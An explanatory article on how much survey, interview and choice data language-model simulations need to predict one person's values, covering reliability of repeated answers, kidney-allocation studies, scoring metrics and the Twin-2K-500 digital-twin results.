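# How Much Data Is Needed to Model One Person's Values Reliably

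## What it means to model one person's values

Researchers can give a language model a real person's interview, questionnaire answers or record of choices, and have it predict how that person would answer new questions. They call the result a digital twin, a generative agent or a simulation. Social scientists hope to use simulations in place of some survey respondents. Developers of AI assistants could use a model of a user's values to help an assistant give better advice, and perhaps act for the user without asking each time. Both uses depend on how much data about a person a model needs before its predictions are reliable.

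Suppose a retired nurse spends two hours telling an interviewer about her childhood, marriage, work and church. She mentions a brother who lived on benefits for years and who, she thinks, could have worked. Nobody asks her about free speech. A language model then has to predict her answers to two items (survey questions with fixed answers) from the General Social Survey, a survey of American attitudes that began in 1972 and is run by the research organisation NORC. The first is whether she would allow somebody who is, in NORC's wording, "against all churches and religion" to make a speech in her town. The second is whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on welfare. The interview contains clues to both answers but doesn't settle either. For example, a devout woman may want to stop the speech, or may think it is no threat to her faith.

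Researchers turn cases like hers into a test in four steps. First, they collect the data. Second, they give it to a model, usually by pasting the transcript or list of answers into the prompt (the text a model reads before it replies) with an instruction to answer as this person would. Third, they give the model held-out items, whose answers it hasn't been shown. Fourth, they compare its predictions with what the person said or did. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this prompting method to simulate about a thousand American adults after a two-hour interview with each of them.

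Instead of prompting a model, researchers can train it by adjusting its weights on data from many people, then test it on others. A model trained this way has often seen how other people answered the question it must predict, but a prompted model has not, so a good score means something different for each.

Answers held back for testing should not already appear in the interview. If the nurse had said there that atheists are welcome to preach in the square, a right answer on the speech item would show only that the model can find a sentence in a transcript. For this reason, Park and colleagues compared their survey items with their interview questions and dropped the near-duplicates. Some overlap is bound to remain, since people reveal opinions when they talk about their lives.

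### What the answers measure

Many of the held-out items record attitudes, such as the nurse's view of welfare spending. Others record personality traits, usually the "Big Five" (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which psychologists score from a person's ratings of short self-descriptions. Some are moral judgments. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) uses the World Values Survey, which covers ethics, religion, politics and trust in more than 70 countries. It rewrites the survey's answers as statements like "I don't believe in life after death", and the model has to pick the one a given respondent would choose. Other items come from economists' games played for money, such as the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give another. AI developers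 also collect their own data by having a person read two AI-written replies and pick the better one.

In ordinary speech "values" means something broader. If the nurse's daughter says that her mother values loyalty, she means something that shows at work, at home and in church, and that would show in a situation neither of them has met. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) similarly defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and serve as "guiding principles in people's lives". An attitude, by contrast, concerns a specific object or action. The ranking of values matters in Schwartz's account because most actions serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but leave a person with less pleasure and independence.

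Most of the simulation research measures attitudes and traits. Michael Bernstein, one of Park's co-authors, said in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that two hours of interview come nowhere near capturing a whole person but seem "enough to gather a sense of your attitudes".

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as people intend, use the word "values" less consistently. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things a system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values. These can differ. For example, clicking a link reveals a preference, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the click may neither benefit the person nor reflect what the person values. *What are human values, and how do we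 align AI to them?* (2024) describes preferences as based on a person's current understanding of the options, and values as the criteria a person uses to choose and does not hold merely as a means to something else.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject what they see as the field's dominant assumption, that preferences represent human values adequately, and argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. If they are right, even a perfect model of the nurse's preferences would not settle what an assistant should do for her. Choices between AI replies may be even weaker evidence of a person's values. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), many datasets of these choices consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which people pick the less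 absurd of two unrealistic replies.

A considered answer to a survey question is probably better evidence of a person's values than a click, but it doesn't establish them. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer someone's value priorities from specific opinion items, since several values may lie behind any one answer. Someone who picks freedom of speech as the country's most important goal is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but might instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears government control. A model could predict both people's answers correctly and be badly wrong about what either would want next.

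The same value can also produce different answers. Since 1984, General Social Survey interviewers have asked some respondents, chosen at random, about spending on "welfare" and others about "assistance to the poor". Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, compared the two groups across 15 surveys and some 29,000 respondents. The share who said the country spends too little was about 44 percentage points lower among those asked about "welfare". Because the wording was assigned at random, at least that share of respondents would apparently have answered differently if asked the other version. The nurse may well be one of them. She could care a great deal about poor people and, with her brother in mind, still want welfare cut. The two phrases arguably name different things, a set of government programmes and a moral aim, which is a reason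 to ask her about both before drawing conclusions.

### Learning one person's values, and acting on them

Individual-level value learning means inferring what one person values from what they say, choose or do. A simulation may do this only implicitly, guessing the nurse's answers without listing what she cares about. Jiang and colleagues define a task, individualistic value reasoning, in which a model infers a general value system from a sample of someone's statements and applies it to new cases, but they score only the model's predictions about those cases.

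How much data it takes to model a person's values depends partly on how orderly those values are. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values are orderly enough to spare researchers much of the work, because some values follow from others. For example, an observer who is confident of one thing a woman values can infer that she also values not having the flu, without watching her avoid it. Schwartz is less hopeful, writing that to recover basic values from opinions, a researcher must ask a large number of questions across many areas of life and may still find no consistent pattern. The flu example does seem too easy, since nearly everyone would rather not have the flu and the inference would work for a complete stranger.

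Personalized alignment means fitting an AI system's behaviour to an individual user's values and preferences. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it in terms of preferences alone. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that the system must stay within ethical limits common to all users. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) contrasts it with two other approaches. In the dominant one, developers train one pattern of behaviour and apply it to everybody. The other adjusts a system to groups, which risks stereotyping their members.

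In their method, each person fills in a 57-item questionnaire that yields a score on each of 19 values. Scores are relative to the person's own average, so a value the person rates below that average gets a negative score. When the user asks for advice, a language model rates how relevant each value is to the question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each score by its relevance rating and uses the two values with the highest products to shape the reply. The nurse's attachment to tradition, however strong, would not shape the reply to a question it had no bearing on.

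Poole and Jahanbakhsh want the priorities in a reply to match the user's, but they do not try to predict what the user would choose. Prediction is also possible without alignment. A firm with an accurate model of the nurse could use it to sell her things she would regret buying.

### Scoring a prediction

Predicting one person's answers differs from predicting a population's. A pollster who wants to know what share of Americans would allow the speech can tolerate errors about individuals as long as they cancel out. If a model swaps the nurse's answer with her neighbour's, the average is still exactly right, but the model may be wrong about both women. A model can also be right about most people without using any information about them individually. If eight people in ten would allow the speech, a model that predicts "allowed" for everyone is right eight times in ten.

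Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, make the distinction exact by splitting each answer in two:

answer = item mean + deviation

The item mean is the average human answer to an item, and a person's deviation is their answer minus that mean. If people average 5 on a seven-point scale and the nurse answers 3, her deviation is −2. A model that has learned something about her, rather than just about people in general, should be able to predict some of that deviation.

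Researchers mostly rely on four scores, and a simulation can do well on one and badly on another. *Exact match* is the share of held-out items on which the simulation picks the same option as the person. It suits items whose options have no natural order, but it counts all misses equally. If the nurse thinks the country spends too little on welfare, predicting "about right" lowers the score as much as predicting "too much".

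*Closeness on a scale* gives partial credit:

closeness = 1 − (distance between prediction and answer ÷ length of the scale)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and a simulation that answers 6. The answers are 1 point apart on a scale 6 points long, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Cautious guesses do well under this scoring. A model that always answers 4 on that scale scores at least 0.5 for any person.

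The other two scores are correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. *Correlation across questions for one person* compares the nurse's answers with the simulation's over many items. If she answers three items with 7, 2 and 4 and the simulation predicts 6, 2 and 5, the correlation is 0.92. But 6, 2 and 5 might be the average answers to those items, in which case the model would score 0.92 without using anything from her interview.

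*Correlation across people for one question* compares different people's answers to the same item, so knowing the item mean doesn't help. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while a model given more information might answer 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, so they score the same on closeness, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. Correlation also has a limitation, because it would count 3 and 5 as perfect even though both answers are wrong.

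Even if a simulation scores well on all four, the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in the simulation as it does in a person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, warn that people and models may reach similar answers in different ways, and therefore also check whether simulated trait scores relate to other measures as human scores do.

### What "reliably" can mean

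One standard is that a model should predict a person's answers about as well as that person's own earlier answers do. People change some of their answers when asked again, so this is a fairer standard than 100% accuracy. On a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, a model can meet it with no data about the person.

A more demanding standard is that the model should tell her apart from other people. One way to check is to shuffle the predictions, giving the nurse's to her neighbour, the neighbour's to somebody else, and so on. Ahn and colleagues point out that this keeps the average and spread of the predictions for each item and removes only their match to particular people. If a simulation's score barely falls after a shuffle, little of the score came from knowledge of individuals. To meet this standard, the model needs data relevant to the item. The remark about her brother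 may help more with the welfare question than another hour about her childhood.

An assistant that acts for a person must be right often enough for the decision at hand. Ninety per cent accuracy is plenty for choosing which news story to show her first. But if errors are independent, the chance of making no mistake in ten decisions is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which is poor if she can't undo those decisions. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall, and a model could be right about her taste in music and wrong about her wishes for medical care. How much data is enough therefore depends on the standard used and, under this standard, on the stakes. For some decisions, asking her one direct question may be more useful than an interview of any length.

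## How consistently people answer the same question twice

The retired nurse may tell an interviewer in March that the country spends too much on welfare, and say in April that it spends about the right amount. She may have changed her mind, or she may have been torn between the two answers all along. A simulation that matches her March answer will miss her April one, however good it is, so researchers need to know how often people change their answers before they can judge how well a simulation does.

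### Stable answers and noise

The standard model in psychology and survey research splits an answer in two:

answer = stable part + noise

The stable part is the answer the nurse would give on average if someone could ask her many times without her remembering. Noise is whatever pushes one particular answer away from that average, such as her mood, a misreading or something she heard on the radio that morning. When a thousand people answer an item, their answers vary partly because the people differ and partly because of noise. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

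reliability = variance of the stable parts ÷ variance of the answers

Nobody can observe the stable parts of people's answers, but researchers can estimate reliability by asking everyone the same question twice. Suppose the noise has the same variance (average squared distance from the mean) both times, and the noise in each answer is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the stable part. The two sets of answers then vary together only because of the stable parts, so their covariance equals the variance of the stable parts. The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two sets' standard deviations. Those standard deviations are equal, so their product is the variance of the answers in either set. The correlation is therefore the variance of the stable parts divided by the variance of the answers, which is the reliability.

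Now imagine a perfect predictor that knows everyone's stable part. Its predictions have the same covariance with the answers, but they contain no noise and so vary less, which makes the bottom half of the correlation smaller:

correlation = variance of stable parts ÷ (√variance of stable parts × √variance of answers) = √reliability

The square root of any reliability between 0 and 1 is larger than the reliability itself. A good enough model can therefore predict a person's answer better than the person's own earlier answer does, because the earlier answer is also noisy. Retest agreement is still a sensible benchmark for a model, though not an upper limit on its accuracy.

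Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a data set in which 2,058 people answered the same 49 items twice, typically about four weeks apart. People's deviations from the item means on the two occasions correlated at 0.612. Predicting people's second answers from their first would therefore score 0.61, while a perfect predictor would score √0.612, or 0.78. A simulation that scored 0.65 would predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do, but it would still miss a good deal of what is stable about them.

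The average of several earlier answers predicts a new answer better than a single one does, because some of the noise cancels out. With a reliability of 0.612, the correlation with a new answer is 0.68 for the average of two earlier answers, 0.73 for four and 0.76 for ten, with a limit of 0.78. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, proves a similar law for yes-or-no outcomes, in which repeating a noisy measurement raises the best achievable accuracy by smaller and smaller amounts. It adds that how high accuracy can go depends on both the measurement's reliability and how relevant its stable part is to the outcome being predicted.

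A simulation's predictions can be noisy too, for instance when a language model gives different answers to the same prompt. The highest correlation that can be expected between predictions and people's answers is then the square root of the product of their reliabilities. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies this formula to the match between a language model's internal representation of demographic groups and the groups' real survey answers. The maximum was 0.84 to 0.96, depending on the type of group, and the observed match was 39 to 74% of it.

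The same thing happens with yes-or-no items. Suppose the nurse has an 80% chance of saying on any given day that she would allow the speech against religion. If researchers ask her twice, she says yes both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and no both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so she agrees with herself 68% of the time. A model that always predicts "yes" for her is right 80% of the time. Some researchers, including Park and colleagues, report normalized accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by the person's own retest agreement. Here it would be 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or 1.18. A model can score above 1 just by predicting her usual answer, so such a score doesn't show that its picture of her views is more accurate than her own.

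A person's answers to an item can match often even when the item's reliability is zero. If everybody in a town has the same 95% chance of saying yes each time they are asked, two answers from the same person will match about 90% of the time, but the item's reliability is zero because no one differs from anyone else in a lasting way. A reliable answer may still be a poor guide to what a person values, since someone could give opposite answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" every time.

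### Telling noise from a change of mind

In practice a second answer is rarely independent of the first. The nurse may remember her first answer and repeat it, which makes her look more consistent than she is. Taking the first survey may also change her views. A question about welfare can lead her to think about a subject on which she had no firm view, or to argue about it with her daughter. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, examined people who took that survey in 2006, 2008 and 2010, and found convincing evidence that taking part changed later answers to at least some items. Practice may also make people more consistent. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, cite British studies in which reliability rose as the same people answered year after year.

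People also change their minds, and in a simple retest every change of mind is counted as noise. A longer interval weakens people's memory of their first answers but leaves more time for change. Park and colleagues retested their participants after two weeks, whereas the General Social Survey's panels were interviewed two years apart. When a simulation is judged against people's agreement with themselves, memory makes it look worse by raising that agreement, while real change makes it look better by lowering it.

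*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares the reliability of simulated and human answers to 12 General Social Survey items, but it measures the two differently. The human benchmark comes from people whom the survey interviewed in 2006 and again in 2008, while the simulated figure comes from two independent answers by the same persona. Only the human figure includes two years of real change, so a simulation that matched it exactly would be noisier than people are on a given day.

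Two askings can't separate noise from change, but three can. Once people may change their minds, it is better to think of the stable part as the view a person holds at the time. Call the correlation between people's views at one asking and their views at the next "stability", and suppose that reliability and stability stay the same throughout. Then:

correlation of neighbouring answers = reliability × stability

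correlation of first and third answers = reliability × stability × stability

Asking people the same question three times makes it possible to separate noise in their answers from change in their views. Noise lowers the correlation between two answers by the same amount however far apart they are, while change lowers it more as time passes. Reliability is therefore the product of the two neighbouring correlations divided by the correlation between the first and third answers. Suppose neighbouring answers correlate at 0.6. If the first and third answers also correlate at 0.6, reliability is 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6 and nobody's view has moved. If they correlate at 0.45, reliability is 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.8 and stability is 0.75, so the answers are less noisy than the 0.6 suggested and some people have changed their minds. If they correlate at 0.36, reliability is 0.36 ÷ 0.36 = 1 and there is no noise.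 A researcher who asked only twice would see a correlation of 0.6 in all three cases and couldn't tell them apart.

The method assumes that a person's next view depends on the current one and not on older ones, which is wrong for somebody who abandons a belief for a year and then returns to it. Antoun and Cernat, who use a version in which people answer the same question five times, also have to assume that the amount of noise is the same each time. They count it as an advantage that the method needs no assumption about memory. That seems too generous, since a person who remembers and repeats last year's answer also repeats its noise, though probably few people remember a survey answer for a year.

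Asking the same question three times also helps show whether adults keep revising their beliefs as they meet new information or settle into them early, which sociologists have debated for decades. If people keep revising, the nurse's most recent answer should predict her next one better than an older answer does, but if her view is settled and only the noise varies, both should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested both accounts on 183 attitudes and behaviours from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014. The pattern was complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better. If that is right, much of what looks like changing opinion over a few years is people wavering around a long-held view, and an interview with the nurse should stay useful for longer than her changing answers suggest.

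### How reliable survey answers are

Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, used the same panels to estimate the reliability of 293 items. They found 62 items above 0.85 and another 71 between 0.70 and 0.85. They conclude that most items did well, though these figures would leave 160 items, more than half, below 0.70. At a reliability of 0.70, a perfect predictor would correlate with people's answers at 0.84. At a reliability of 0.40, the correlation would be only 0.63, and 15 items had reliabilities below 0.40. Most of those 15 were about racial and gender discrimination or racial stereotypes, subjects anyone trying to learn a person's values would want to ask about.

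Real events caused some of this apparent noise. The recession of 2007 to 2009 put people out of work between interviews, so hours worked and unemployment had lower reliability than most other items about work, even though people were presumably reporting them accurately. Hout and Hastings suggest that Barack Obama's election in 2008 may have had a similar effect on other items. Even when people are asked three times, a sudden change in their circumstances can be mistaken for careless answering.

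People report facts more consistently than opinions. Antoun and Cernat estimated the reliability of 14 survey measures in seven countries between 2001 and 2020, using answers from about 340,000 people. Factual items, such as education and household size, had a predicted reliability of about 0.94, compared with about 0.77 for items that asked people to assess their own health or their satisfaction with life, work or income. For the American General Social Survey, they quote earlier estimates by Duane Alwin of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68 for the rest. The nurse will probably report how often she goes to church more consistently than her opinion of welfare.

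How a survey asks a question also matters. Antoun and Cernat found that the reliability of health ratings differed between surveys that asked about health now and surveys that asked about health in general. Average reliability also ranged from about 0.85 in South Korea and Russia to 0.94 in the United States, although the surveys did not all cover the same items. So no single figure describes how consistent people are, and a benchmark from one questionnaire may not suit another.

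### Choosing who gets a kidney

General surveys seldom force people to choose between things they care about, but in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis included only people who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 in a first study and 52 in a second.

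When nearly everyone favoured the same patient for a transplant, individuals also stuck to their own choice about 99% of the time. They departed from it more often on controversial cases. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate as about 10 to 18%, though their averages for the four truly controversial cases run from 10 to 14%. In one of the hard cases, participants chose Patient A over Patient B 53% of the time. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, was obese and would be able to work twice as many hours.

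These percentages measure how often people departed from their own most frequent choice, not how often two of their answers disagree. In the case just described, people made their usual choice 86% of the time on average. If their answers were independent, two answers from the same person would match only about 80% of the time. As with the nurse and the speech, a person's usual choice would predict a new answer better than their last answer would.

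The averages also hide large differences between people. In the second study, 15 to 23 people always gave the same answer to a given hard case, while a few answered almost at random. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

Participants seem to have wavered because the two patients seemed nearly equal to them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, such as years of life gained, and added these weights into a score for each patient. On the hard cases, people tended to be less consistent when the two scores were closer (the correlation between the gap in scores and consistency was 0.43). Carelessness seems a less likely explanation. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that broke with their usual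 choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in the case above.

This inconsistency makes it harder to learn a person's values efficiently. If the nurse would obviously give a kidney to a patient who gains 20 years over one who gains none, asking her adds nothing. To find out how many extra years of life would outweigh a dependent child in her choice between patients, a researcher has to ask about cases near the point where she switches from one patient to the other, which is where her answers are least consistent.

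Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. This small gap understates how much more people resemble their past selves than they resemble strangers. When the researchers trained models on answers generated from a fixed rule, the models agreed only 89% of the time, so more than half of the disagreement within a person could come from fitting models to so few answers. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and should have been less noisy.

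### Different ways of being inconsistent

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with many more people. Its results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. The sessions were about two days apart and each contained 60 pairs, with six pairs appearing twice in every session. Each patient had eight features, now including past violent crimes and alcohol use. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

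On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the features favored different options. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight given to each feature changed. Models from sessions further apart were less consistent, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided people at the median on both the consistency of their answers and the consistency of their fitted models.

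| Answers to repeated pairs | Model fitted to each session | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features in much the same way |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Weighed many features and kept changing their importance |

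Splitting people at the median puts about half of them in the unstable group no matter how common instability is. The way their answers change is more informative than the size of the groups. Someone who changes answers but keeps weighing the same features in the same way is probably facing close calls. If the weights keep shifting, the person may be reconsidering or may be answering without much of a method. People whose weights shifted did spend less time on their choices than those who changed answers but kept the same weights.

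Inconsistent people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they instead fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, early language model, on everyone's choices together, the gap shrank to 5 points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in every group. A newer model might find patterns that these missed, but a model of any size would still be unable to predict the part of a choice that is noise.

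For people unstable on both measures, prediction error also rose as they made more choices after the model was trained, in three of the four tests. The rise was slow. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that a model trained on the first session lost a little under one percentage point of accuracy each time the number of later choices doubled. The experiment lasted little more than a week for most people, so it doesn't show how accurate a model of someone's values would remain over years.

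People's choices alone don't show why they answer inconsistently. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about the same sort of decision, using two pairs of patients that had produced inconsistent answers in Boerstler's study. Four people changed their minds about whether some feature mattered while explaining themselves. One had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant as irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some interviewees wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who lacks information they want may make different assumptions at different times, and so choose differently without any change in values.

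Half of the interviewees also reasoned in ways that a sum of weights can't capture. One considered whether a patient had children but not how many, because losing a parent seemed terrible whether one child suffered it or two. Others considered time on the waiting list only once it approached the five to ten years that people typically survive on dialysis. Even if someone applies a rule like this consistently, a model that adds up weights may assign different weights in each session, depending on which patients came up. Some of the shifting in the larger experiment could therefore come from the models rather than the people.

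### Which answer a model should learn

When a person's answers to the same question differ, a system that learns from them has to decide how much weight to give each one. If the aim is only to predict the next answer, the weights can be calculated from the correlations between three successive answers. Take again an item on which neighbouring answers correlate at 0.6. If the first and third answers also correlate at 0.6, all the inconsistency is noise, and the best prediction of the third answer gives the first two equal weight. If they correlate at 0.45, there has been some real change, and the second answer should get between three and four times the weight of the first. The system should ignore the older answer only if they correlate at 0.36, which means there is no noise at all. Relying on the latest answer alone is therefore usually a mistake. For social attitudes, if Kiley and Vaisey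 are right that most are fairly settled, something close to a plain average should work well.

These weights come from data on many people, though, so they describe an item rather than an individual. The nurse may be one of the few whose view of welfare has really changed, perhaps because she lost her savings and learned what it is like to apply for help. Averaging her old and new answers would then produce a position she has never held.

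Even a steady trend in someone's choices can be hard to interpret. Over the sessions, the more consistent people in *Moral Change or Noise?* came to rely on fewer features. They may have been taking a shortcut because they were tired, which would make their early answers a better guide to their values, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favor the later answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices can't show which explanation is right. They note that some training methods give recent choices more weight and others tolerate random errors, but that a developer has to know why people's choices change before picking one.

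The remaining candidate is the considered answer, which a person gives after thinking the question through and explaining it. The interviews give good reason to choose it, because people who talked through their reasons noticed considerations they had missed and revised their opinions to reflect more of what they cared about. If an assistant writes to the nurse's senator about welfare on her behalf, she would presumably want the letter to express the view she reached after thinking about her brother and about poor people in general, rather than an average of her moods.

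But considered answers have problems of their own. An interviewer's questions may steer people towards reasons they would not have thought of, and a different interviewer might have steered them towards others. Taking more time doesn't guarantee consistency either. In both kidney experiments, slower answers tended to be less stable, probably because hard cases take longer. People can also be wrong about their own reasoning. In the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings fitted actual choices worst among the most consistent people, who relied on few features but believed they had used more. When participants ranked the features, the gap between what they said and what they did was about the same in every group. If the nurse says she weighs a patient's age, family and time on the list, but her choices depend almost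 entirely on age, it isn't obvious whether an assistant should follow her account or her choices.

Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating a question on different days when the decision is grave and involves hard cases. They think a single survey is good enough when inconsistent answers hardly matter, as in choosing between a chocolate bar and a piece of fruit. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could also point out people's inconsistencies to them. If people then say they have changed their minds, the system can drop their old answers.

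She may instead say that the two options seem about equally good to her. Then neither answer was a mistake, and her values may be stable. A model that picked her more frequent choice would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. For many decisions that would be harmless, since she would accept either outcome. But as Boerstler and colleagues note, the two patients waiting for the kidney care which of them gets it, so a system that acts on such judgments needs to record when a person has no firm preference.

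## Simulations built from five hundred survey answers

Park and colleagues did not make their two-hour interviews public, so other researchers can't rebuild their simulations or check how much the interviews revealed about the answers to the test questions. A team at Columbia University instead gave participants questionnaires that took about as long as the interviews, and published the answers. In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe this data set, Twin-2K-500, and a first test in which simulations seemed to do well. Several of the same researchers then asked the same people new questions, added comparisons missing from the first test, and were much less impressed with the simulations.

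### The first test

Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,509 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sampled by age, sex and ethnicity to represent the country. From late January to early March 2025, 2,058 of them completed all four waves of questionnaires, which took an average of about 2.4 hours per person. The fifth or so who dropped out may have been less patient or less careful than the rest, which would make the final sample a little easier to predict than the public.

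The first three waves contained 500 questions. Fourteen asked for demographic facts such as age, income and political party. Another 279 came from personality scales, 85 from tests of reasoning and knowledge, and 34 from economic tasks such as the dictator game. Another 48 came from 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment, and the last 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a stated price. Only three of the personality scales, with 46 questions between them, deal with values at all directly. They cover individualism and collectivism, how people weigh personal success against getting on with others, and concern for the environment.

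Toubia and colleagues held back each person's answers to the 88 questions on biases and prices, and had the simulations predict them from the other 412 answers. In the fourth wave, they asked the same people those 88 questions again to measure retest agreement. They scored questions with two options by exact match and the others by closeness on a scale. Simulations run on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 71.7%, while people's two sets of answers agreed at 81.7%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%.

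Random guessing, however, scored 59.2% on the same questions, a normalized accuracy of 72%. The simulations beat guessing by about 12.5 percentage points, a little over half of the roughly 22.5 points by which people's own repeat answers beat it.

Some of the simulations' answers were also oddly uniform. In one experiment, about 80% of participants approved of a doctor's decision to operate on a patient, compared with 100% of the simulations. The first test did not compare the simulations with a language model given only a person's demographics, or one given no information about the person, so it didn't show how much of the overall score came from predicting the usual answer for everyone.

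### The same people, new questions

Peng and colleagues made those comparisons. Between April and June 2025 they invited the participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies covered subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy, political donations, luxury goods and misinformation. Across them, the researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely a person would be to share a particular article. They preregistered the outcomes and the main scores, so they could not choose convenient ones afterwards. The team released a preprint in 2025, and *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* reproduces the accompanying news release.

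This time Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete record of more than 500 answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and had it take the new surveys as that person. For comparison, they also had it take the surveys with only the 14 demographic facts about each person, and again with no personal information. They also drew answers at random.

To score accuracy on each outcome, Peng and colleagues divided the mean absolute difference between people's answers and their simulations' answers by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If three people answer 2, 5 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their simulations answer 3, 5 and 5, the mean difference is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Peng and colleagues then averaged the scores across outcomes. They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome and averaged those correlations.

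| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (answers drawn at random) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record raised accuracy by only 0.002 over using demographics alone, a difference small enough to be chance. The full simulations were 0.119 more accurate than random answers, while the model with no personal information was 0.105 more accurate. Nearly nine tenths of the full simulations' advantage over random answers therefore didn't depend on information about the person being simulated.

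### Why accuracy looks good and correlation doesn't

A high accuracy score is easy to get. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, guessing the middle every time would score 0.75. Real answers often bunch towards one end, and a language model can often guess which end without knowing who is answering. Its predictions are then already fairly close to most people's answers, so facts about one individual can improve the score only a little.

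A simulation can gain accuracy by guessing where most answers fall, but this does not raise its correlation across people. On a rating of how little control people felt they had, simulations with the full record had an accuracy of 0.907, against 0.892 for those with demographics only. The correlation rose much more, from 0.105 with demographics only to 0.555 with the full record, so the full record helped the model a good deal in distinguishing people who felt more in control from those who felt less. Peng and colleagues chose this exceptional outcome because the two scores diverge so sharply on it.

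The average correlation of 0.197 is low. It accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers (0.197 squared), and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so it isn't due to chance. But some of it may not come from the personal data. In some studies, different participants saw different versions of a question, and the version can change a model's answer even when the model has no information about the participant. That is why the simulations without personal data still had a correlation of 0.080. The full simulations used the same versions, so part of their 0.197 presumably comes from these differences too.

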